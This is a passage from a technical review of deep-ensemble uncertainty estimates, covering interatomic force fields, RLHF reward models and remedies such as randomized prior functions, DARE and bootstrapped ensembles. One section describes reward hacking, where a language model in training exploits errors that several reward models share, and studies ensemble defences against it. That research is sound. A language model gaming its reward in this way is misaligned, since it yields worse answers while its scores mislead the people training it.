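Kurniawan and colleagues considered whether the activation function was responsible for the overconfidence. Their networks used the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out for large inputs, so the predictions might stop changing far from the data. The hidden units were saturated in strongly compressed graphene, but they were also saturated near its normal spacing, where the predictions were good, so saturation is an incomplete explanation. Members' predictions can also flatten out at different values, so saturation would explain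 a constant spread better than a falling one. SchNet, a different network design, was also overconfident far from the data.

A much larger test covers molecules closer to the training data. In *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026) trained four networks and evaluated them on 3.76 million held-out molecules. The rank correlation between the spread of the networks' predictions and the error was only 0.229, where 1 would mean that both gave the same ranking of molecules. They then labeled the half of the molecules with the larger spread unreliable and the other half reliable. These labels were correct for 57.6% of molecules, while labeling every prediction reliable would have been correct for 60%.

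That comparison makes the ensemble look worse than it was. The study counted a prediction as unreliable if its error exceeded 1.64 kilocalories per mole. Only 40% of the predictions were unreliable, so flagging half of them guaranteed some false alarms. A perfect ranking would have been right for at most 90% of the predictions, and random flags for 50%. The published percentages imply that about 48% of the flagged predictions were unreliable, compared with 32% of the others. The spread therefore gave a weak but real warning, while calling everything reliable gives none. The poor score was due partly to the threshold and partly to the spread.

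Mehdi and colleagues were promoting a small classifier as an alternative to the ensemble. It uses a single force field's internal features and classified 71.6% of the molecules correctly. Unlike the ensemble, it was trained on examples of reliable and unreliable predictions, so the comparison shows that labelled errors are useful, but not that the ensemble's members were badly trained.

### When the threshold is at fault

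A study of tungsten is a clearer example of uncertainty estimates that rank errors well but lead to bad decisions. Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification*, used ensembles of six linear models, so their results are better evidence about thresholds than about neural networks. They trained the models on a mixture of slightly deformed crystals and small spheres of atoms, then tested them on structures with other kinds of defects, all deliberately unfamiliar. The models' disagreement correlated strongly with the force errors, yet the decision rule flagged only 0.076% of the structures.

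The threshold came from the errors on the training data. The spheres were much harder to fit than the crystals, and their large errors pushed the single threshold so high that almost nothing exceeded it. Shuang and colleagues suggest that ensembles could use a separate threshold for each group of similar structures. They also report that the ensemble underpredicted errors on such mixed data, so its low estimates were part of the problem too. If every spread is too small by the same factor, the ranking is unaffected, but a rule that compares spreads with a threshold based on errors misses structures that it should flag.

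Some other ensembles of force fields have achieved high coverage. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025), the range from the lowest to the highest prediction of 500 models missed only 2.1% of reference energies and 3.3% of forces. The method draws these models from a distribution designed to represent the errors that remain because no choice of parameters fits all the data. A deep ensemble varies the random starting weights instead, so if the model is too simple for the data, all members may make the same error, and their spread will not reflect it.

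A full ensemble of large pretrained force fields takes a lot of compute, so newer work often trains several small output networks on top of one shared model. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer, 2026) tested these shallow ensembles on familiar materials and on molecules attached to surfaces. On familiar materials, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error reached 0.64. With the same training data and an older shared model, the correlation was negative on four of the seven surface data sets, so larger uncertainty tended to go with smaller error. With a newer shared model and more varied training data, it was negative on only one.

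Calibration also got worse on the surface data. Schmid and colleagues measured the gap between stated and actual coverage on a scale from 0 to 0.5. The shallow ensembles' gap was below 0.01 in the best cases on familiar materials, but some of the methods they tested averaged more than 0.35 on the surface data. They also tried the distance to the nearest training structures as a substitute for disagreement, but it was not a reliable guide to error either, with a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.26 on familiar materials.

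### Reward models that agree on the wrong answer

When an ensemble scores a language model's answers during training, optimisation favours answers that the ensemble overrates. The scores come from reward models, which are networks trained on human preferences. Training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. If this goes too far, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. Coste and colleagues (2023) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) studied ensembles of reward models as a remedy, and *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the predominant way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty.

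*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three established ways to combine the members' scores: take their mean, take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of their variance from the mean. The last two are lower bounds of a sort, whereas Bayesian optimisation uses an optimistic upper bound. In Bayesian optimisation, an overrated candidate wastes one measurement, which then corrects the model. In language-model training, often nothing corrects an overrated answer, so caution makes more sense.

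The table shows invented scores from five reward models for a sound answer and two bad ones.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Bad, fools one model | 6.0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Bad, fools all five | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The mean ranks the answer that one model overrates above the sound answer. This is a failure of the decision rule, because the members clearly disagreed about that answer and the mean doesn't account for disagreement. Both cautious rules reject it. But all three rules rank the answer that every model overrates above the sound answer. In this case the uncertainty estimate has failed, because nothing in the scores distinguishes the bad answer from an excellent one, so no other way of combining them could identify it as bad.

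According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the argument for taking the lowest score is that overoptimisation cannot occur as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. This condition has to hold for every answer that training might reach. If each of five models independently overrated one answer in ten, all five would overrate only one answer in 100,000, but if they shared all their errors, they would all overrate one in ten. Training favours high-scoring answers, so even rare shared errors can matter.

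The evidence suggests that reward models share many errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews the earlier experiments. Coste and colleagues found that combining scores cautiously substantially reduced overoptimisation, particularly when the preference labels were noisy. Noisy labels suit ensembles if they lead members to make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues compared reward models that differed from pretraining onwards with ones that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, the later training on human preferences. The models that differed from pretraining onwards held up better, but they still shared some failures that the language model could exploit.

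Ensemble members that start from one pretrained model vary much less than those of an ordinary deep ensemble. In the earlier two-weight model, members with the same starting weights would be identical. Fine-tuned reward models still differ in their new output layers and the order of their training data, but they start with the same features. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles whose members each had small trained adjustments inside the network resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that shared everything except a final linear layer. This fits the idea that members that share more of the network also share more errors.

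Newer proposals often change how training uses the uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* recommends predicting a distribution of possible rewards for each answer, and derives from it the single reward that training should use. This could replace a hand-tuned variance penalty with one that follows from the predicted distribution. It would help when only one of the five models overrates an answer, but to help when all five do, the distribution would also have to be wide where the models agree.

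Disagreement has also been a poor guide for choosing which data to collect. As *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* recounts, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained reward models on different random samples of the data and asked for new labels where the models disagreed most. This worked no better than choosing examples at random. The models' disagreement was only weakly related to their errors, which Gleave and Irving attributed partly to the models being similar, since all were fine-tuned from the same language model.

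## Experiments that change the ensemble to correct its bounds

A cautious decision rule cannot help where the members agree on a wrong answer, so researchers have also tried changing the bounds. Some remedies rescale the bounds after the ensemble produces them, some make the members disagree more away from the data, and some add the uncertainty that comes from noisy outcomes. One replaces disagreement between members with a trained uncertainty output.

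### Rescaling finished bounds

Suppose an ensemble has a spread of 0.2 at a point whose value we know exactly and 0.02 at a distant point. Multiplying both spreads by c leaves the bounds at the known point ten times as wide as those at the distant one. If the prediction is right at the known point and wrong by 0.1 at the distant one, the c with the lowest NLL over the two points is 3.54. The bounds then extend 0.71 either side of the known value, but only 0.07 either side of the distant prediction, which is off by 0.1.

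Recalibration usually means choosing c on held-back data, and it requires little else. More flexible versions use a different multiple for each stated level of coverage, but each multiple still applies at every input, so the ten-to-one ratio remains. The standard method for classifiers is temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by one number. Gillis and Trappenberg list it as the baseline for calibration after training. With two classes, a score gap of 4 gives a probability of 98%, and dividing the scores by 2 lowers this to 88% without changing how the images rank by confidence.

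Conformal prediction chooses the multiple, c, by ranking. For example, the user holds back 19 points, divides the error at each by the spread there, and sorts the 19 ratios. For 90% bounds, c is the 18th smallest. If a new point comes from the same source as the held-back ones, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 are sorted, so the probability that it is no larger than c is at least 18 in 20, or 90%. This argument doesn't require Gaussian errors, an accurate network or a sensible spread.

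Guaranteeing 90% coverage requires at least nine held-back points, and guaranteeing 95% requires at least 19. With only two held-back points, as in the eight-point tests of hyper-deep ensembles, using the larger of the two ratios guarantees only two-thirds coverage.

The coverage guarantee also applies only to the average over inputs. Suppose nine inputs in ten lie near the training data, where the bounds contain 97% of outcomes, and the rest lie far away, where the bounds contain 27%. Overall coverage is then the guaranteed 90%. If the data change so that half the inputs lie far away, the same bounds contain only 62% of outcomes. The ranking argument no longer applies, because the new points don't come from the same source as the held-back ones. Calibrating each group of inputs separately would give each group its own guarantee, but this requires held-back points from each group, so it can't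 be done for a region without data.

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes consider overall coverage on a test set a poor measure because it is relatively easy to tune. In *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022), they instead simulate many data sets from a known function and count how often the bounds contain the true value at each input.

### Closing the bounds at known points

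Bounds keep some width at noise-free training points when some members do not fit those points. The user can check for this by looking at each member's training errors. Longer training, a weaker penalty or less dropout should reduce both these errors and the spread between the members' predictions.

Heiss and colleagues retrained hyper-deep ensembles and found that a better fit to the training data does not keep the members' predictions apart where there is no data. Fully correcting the bounds therefore also requires a source of disagreement in those regions.

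### Adding a random function to each member

In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018), each ensemble member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random network. Training adjusts the first network until the sum fits the data. If the trainable network is flexible enough, it cancels the random function at the training points, so the members agree there. It isn't trained to do this elsewhere, so the members can differ away from the data.

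The two-weight model shows why this works. An ordinary weight penalty made its fully trained members identical. Now give each member a fixed function a₁x + a₂x², with random a₁ and a₂, and penalise only the trainable weights. With a very weak penalty, each trainable weight becomes (1 − a₁ − a₂)/2, and the member as a whole is

f(x) = (x + x²)/2 + (a₁ − a₂)(x − x²)/2

This is the same function as in the unpenalised ensemble, so the spread is again zero at the training point and 4.24s at x = 3, where s is the standard deviation of a₁ and a₂. The spread no longer depends on stopping the training early. The fixed function can also have a different form from the trainable one. For example, adding a random constant to the fixed function would make the members disagree at x = 0, where the original model always predicts zero.

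With noisy data, each member also needs its own noisy copy of the outcomes. For example, suppose a model with one weight, f(x) = wx, has a prior variance of 1 for w and is fitted to one reading at x = 1 with a noise variance of 1. The exact posterior variance of w is 0.5. If each member starts from a random weight a drawn from the prior, adds fresh noise to the reading and penalises changes from a at the strength that matches the prior, its final weight is the average of a and the noisy reading. The variance over members is then (1 + 1)/4, which is also 0.5. Without the fresh noise it would be 0.25. Osband and colleagues proved that this procedure gives exact posterior samples for any linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior.

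All the experiments with neural networks were in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. An ensemble trained on data without rewards may learn to predict zero everywhere, which gives the program no reason to explore. In one test, the program moved down a grid of N rows, one row per step. It received a small penalty for each move right, and earned a reward only if it moved right every time. Random exploration would need about 2ᴺ attempts to find the reward.

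Osband and colleagues compared three ensembles of 20 networks, all trained on randomly varied data. The first had no other source of disagreement, the second penalized each network's distance from its starting weights, and the third had added random functions. Only the third succeeded on large grids, and its learning time grew roughly with N³, where N is the grid's side length. In a harder task, swinging up a pole and balancing it, the third ensemble was the only method tested that earned a positive total reward.

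These effects are large, but they show how well an ensemble explores, not how wide its bounds are. An ensemble could explore well with bounds that are far too wide. The later Neural Testbed provides evidence from supervised learning that adding random functions improves joint predictions, although it drew those functions from the same process as the data.

The user also has to choose the size and shape of the random functions. If they vary more sharply than the trainable network can compensate for, the members will disagree at training points. *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weng, 2023) reports that functions designed to differ as much as possible led to faster learning than random ones.

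### Anchoring members to their starting weights

Penalising each member's distance from its own random starting weights is a simpler way to keep members different from one another. In the linear case, this penalty gives the same posterior samples as an added function. Gillis and Trappenberg trace such anchored ensembles to work by Pearce and colleagues in 2020. Some versions anchor to a separate random draw instead, which means storing a second set of weights.

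In the grid experiment, anchoring gave little or no benefit at any penalty strength. Osband and colleagues suggest that a penalty on the weights may have little control over a network's output because there are so many weights. An added function acts on the output directly. It also represents the prior, so the starting weights can be chosen just to give training a good starting point.

### Matching the random function to the network

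Neither method quite gives a Bayesian posterior for a very wide network, because K, the kernel of the untrained outputs, differs from the neural tangent kernel Θ. He et al. correct for this by adding to each member a fixed random function that supplies the missing variance. To build it, they multiply the gradient of the member's initial output with respect to its weights by a fresh set of random weights. They leave out the last layer because the initial output already contains its contribution. An ensemble of infinitely wide members built this way has exactly the posterior under Θ.

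In the earlier example with one training point, this would widen the bounds by 54% at one test input and 41% at the other. The method adds very little computation or memory to an ordinary deep ensemble.

He et al. first tested the corrected ensemble on 20 slightly noisy points from the curve x sin x, grouped in two clusters. It closely matched the exact posterior, while the plain and anchored ensembles were too confident away from the clusters. This shows that the theory works for networks with 512 units per layer, though on only one curve.

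They then trained ensembles on the first 700,000 flights in a 2008 record of delays and tested them on later flights. The corrected ensembles had a slightly worse NLL than plain ones when the test flights closely followed the training flights, but a better one as the data changed. On handwritten digits, the corrected ensembles' error rate was about 0.2% higher. When the test also included unfamiliar letters, their error among predictions with a confidence of 0.6 was over 15% lower than the other ensembles'. The ensembles showed no clear difference on CIFAR-10 photographs mixed with house numbers.

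The size of the added function also matters. He et al. found that changing its scale relative to the class labels could improve performance on unfamiliar data while worsening it on familiar data. Validation on familiar data alone cannot determine the right balance between the two.

### Rewarding large weights

de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, reverse the usual weight penalty. Their method, DARE, rewards a network for having large weights as long as its training loss stays below a threshold. When the loss rises above the threshold, the reward switches off until the fit recovers. Weights that hardly affect the training predictions can grow most, so an unusual input that activates them should make the members disagree.

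For a linear model, de Mathelin and colleagues derive how much each weight should vary across the ensemble. Suppose there are two inputs, neither of which affects the outcome, with typical sizes of 1 and 0.1 in the training data. If the threshold lets members err by 0.14 at a typical training point, the two weights get standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. At a new point where both inputs equal 1, the spread of predictions is 1.0, because the second input is ten times its typical size.

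The spread of 0.14 at ordinary training points is harmless if the data are noisy, but wrong if they are exact. In this example, a stricter threshold would shrink both spreads by the same factor, so it could not close the bounds at the data without narrowing them elsewhere. The derivation assumes that weights vary independently, so they cannot offset each other to make members agree at the known point, as they can in the two-weight model.

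In the main test, ensembles of five members each counted vehicles in images from traffic cameras. The table gives the NLL on familiar cameras, new cameras, images where a bus blocks much of the view, and images blurred by water on the lens. The repulsive ensemble penalises members whose weights are too similar.

| Ensemble | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Bus in view | Wet lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
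| Plain | 1.03 | 6.04 | 3.66 | 2.25 |
| Anchored | 1.00 | 6.03 | 3.86 | 2.25 |
| Repulsive | 1.06 | 5.05 | 3.67 | 2.22 |
| DARE | 1.18 | 3.64 | 2.99 | 2.33 |

DARE greatly reduced the NLL on new cameras but raised it by 0.15 on familiar ones. Its calibration error on new cameras fell only from 0.28 to 0.23, so its forecasts there were still badly calibrated. On the wet-lens images, its calibration error was lower but its NLL was no better. The scores include the estimated data noise, so they do not show how much of the gain came from disagreement.

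Anchoring made almost no difference, though this may not have been a fair test. De Mathelin and colleagues chose the anchoring strength using held-out familiar images, as the method's inventors recommend. This favours settings that predict accurately near the training set, regardless of whether they widen the bounds elsewhere. DARE avoids this problem by fixing an acceptable loss in advance, here 25% above the plain ensemble's validation loss, and then making the weights as large as that loss allows.

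Applying DARE directly to classifiers failed because large weights make class probabilities more extreme, which increased confidence on unfamiliar images. De Mathelin and colleagues switched to squared error and measured how well the uncertainty separated clothing pictures from handwritten digits. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, an ordinary ensemble scored 62.7 and DARE scored 97.4. But a plain ensemble trained on squared error scored 93.0, so most of the improvement came from the change of loss. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, DARE did worse than the ordinary ensemble, scoring 82.7 against 86.4. The method currently works only with fully connected layers, although these can sit on top of another network.

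### Representing the luck of the sample

All members of a deep ensemble are trained on the same outcomes, so their disagreement does not reflect how their predictions would vary with a different noisy sample. For example, if each member is a single constant fitted to the same eight readings of one quantity, with noise of standard deviation 1, every fully trained member learns the average of the readings. The spread is therefore zero, although that average is typically wrong by 0.35.

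Bagging, also called the bootstrap, imitates drawing new samples from the population. If each member gets its own eight points, drawn with replacement from the data, the members' averages have a standard deviation of about 0.33, which is close to the correct value.

The same procedure is harmful when the readings are exact. With eight points, each member's sample has a 34% chance of omitting any given point. If the members that lack a point all miss it by 0.3 in the same direction, and the rest fit it exactly, the ensemble's spread at that point is 0.14 even though we know the value. Leaving out a noisy reading is reasonable because repeating the experiment would have produced a different one, but an exact reading would have stayed the same.

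Sluijterman and colleagues train an ordinary deep ensemble without leaving out any data points, and save a copy of each member after 70% of its training. For each member, they then simulate new outcomes at the same inputs from its predicted mean and noise, and repeat the last 30% of training on these outcomes, starting from the saved copy. The saved copy has usually settled near one solution, so the change in its predictions mostly reflects the new outcomes rather than a new random start. The original members still make the predictions, so accuracy is unchanged.

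The half-width of the resulting bounds is

t · √(σ_data² + σ_start² / M)

where σ_data comes from the retraining, σ_start is the disagreement among the original members, M is their number and t allows for having few of them. For 95% bounds with five members, t is 2.78.

To test the method, Sluijterman and colleagues fitted random forests to eight of the UCI data sets and treated the forests as the true functions. They simulated 100 data sets from each and checked 80% bounds at every test input. Bootstrapped deep ensembles had more accurate coverage than plain ones on seven of the eight. On the concrete data, coverage typically differed from 80% by 16 percentage points for the bootstrapped ensemble, 29 for the plain one and 57 for the ordinary bootstrap. On the yacht data, even the bootstrapped ensemble's coverage typically differed from 80% by 33 points. The method takes 30% more training,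 and each prediction needs two passes per member.

The separate estimates were also fairly accurate. The sum of σ_data² and σ_start² was within 5% of the true variance in three of four simulations and about 20% too high in the fourth. On simulated protein data, the randomness of the outcomes contributed most of the variance with fewer than 5,000 training points and a substantial share with more.

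However, this remedy could make bounds even narrower in a gap between noise-free points. Retraining on simulated outcomes changes almost nothing when the estimated noise is near zero, so only the members' disagreement remains, and the formula divides the variance of their predictions by M. For the five earlier predictions of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.8, the 95% half-width would be 0.20, compared with 0.39 for the plain ensemble. Dividing by M is correct if the members' errors average out, but in a gap they may all make the same error. Sluijterman and colleagues warn against trusting these intervals where training data are scarce and against using them to detect unfamiliar inputs.

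### Training the width directly

NOMU, the method of Heiss and colleagues, uses one network for the prediction and another for a raw uncertainty r(x), instead of relying on disagreement among ensemble members. The second network also takes the features in the first network's last hidden layer as input, so it can use what the first has learned about which inputs matter, but training it does not change the prediction. A final formula converts r(x) to an uncertainty between a small minimum and a fixed maximum.

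The loss has three terms:

Σ (f̂(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + 0.1 · Σ r(xᵢ)² + 0.01 · average of exp(−30 · r(x))

The first term fits the outcomes. The second pulls the uncertainty towards zero at the training points. The third is an average over the whole input region and pushes the uncertainty upwards there. Training approximates this average with artificial points drawn at random from the region, which need no outcomes. The numbers are the settings from the toy experiments.

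If the uncertainty network could output only a constant, the best value with eight training points would be about 0.05, a compromise between the last two terms. A flexible network can do better by staying near zero at the eight points and rising between them. How quickly it rises depends on its regularisation, so the width of the bounds between points still reflects an assumption about how smooth the function is. Heiss and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the bounds approximate the highest and lowest values that any plausible function through the data could take.

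NOMU needs only one pair of networks, and a user can add the uncertainty network to a prediction network that is already trained. Its clearest advantage over deep ensembles was on random functions of one input, where its average NLL was −1.65, compared with −0.38 for deep ensembles, although part of that difference may come from better predictions.

The method assumes that the user can specify the input region, and the loss does not push the uncertainty upwards outside it. When inputs have many dimensions, uniformly drawn points may also miss the small part of the region where realistic inputs lie. Heiss and colleagues suggest drawing the points from unlabelled data or a generative model. The basic version also assumes negligible noise.

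### More members, or members from one network

Adding members to an ensemble makes the width of its bounds less erratic, since a standard deviation estimated from only five predictions is noisy, but it cannot correct an error that all members share. In the grid experiment of Osband and colleagues, larger ensembles did better, but the gain levelled off fairly early. The force-field ensembles for carbon had 100 members, and their bounds were still too narrow far from their training data.

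Kirsch tried to get more ensemble members without more training. Many image networks compute scores for each part of an image and then average them. He removed the averaging step from several pretrained networks and treated each part's scores as the prediction of a separate member, which gave up to 49 members in the ResNet-type networks. He tested whether accuracy improved when the networks rejected their most uncertain images. The largest ensembles generally had better accuracy and NLL than the original networks but worse calibration error, and he calls the results "mixed but promising". Parts of an image can also disagree because only one of them contains the object, so their disagreement doesn't measure model uncertainty alone.

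Many of these remedies have been tested mainly by the people who proposed them. Gillis and Trappenberg still list diversity and calibration under changed data as open problems in 2026. The table gives the best-supported remedy for each symptom.

| Symptom | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds wrong by the same factor everywhere | Compare the best c for held-back points near and far from the training data | One calibration factor, or conformal prediction |
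| Wide bounds at exact training points | Look at each member's training errors | Train on every point until the members fit; NOMU if the data are few and exact |
| Narrow bounds away from the data | Hold back a whole region or group, and compare errors with spreads | Added random functions; DARE for regression with fully connected layers |
| Erratic widths at similar inputs | Retrain with new random starts | Ten to 20 members |
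| Poor coverage of the true function with noisy data | Simulate new outcomes and count coverage at each input | Bootstrapped deep ensembles, near the data only |
| Coverage falls after the data change | Track coverage by date or group | Recalibrate on new data |
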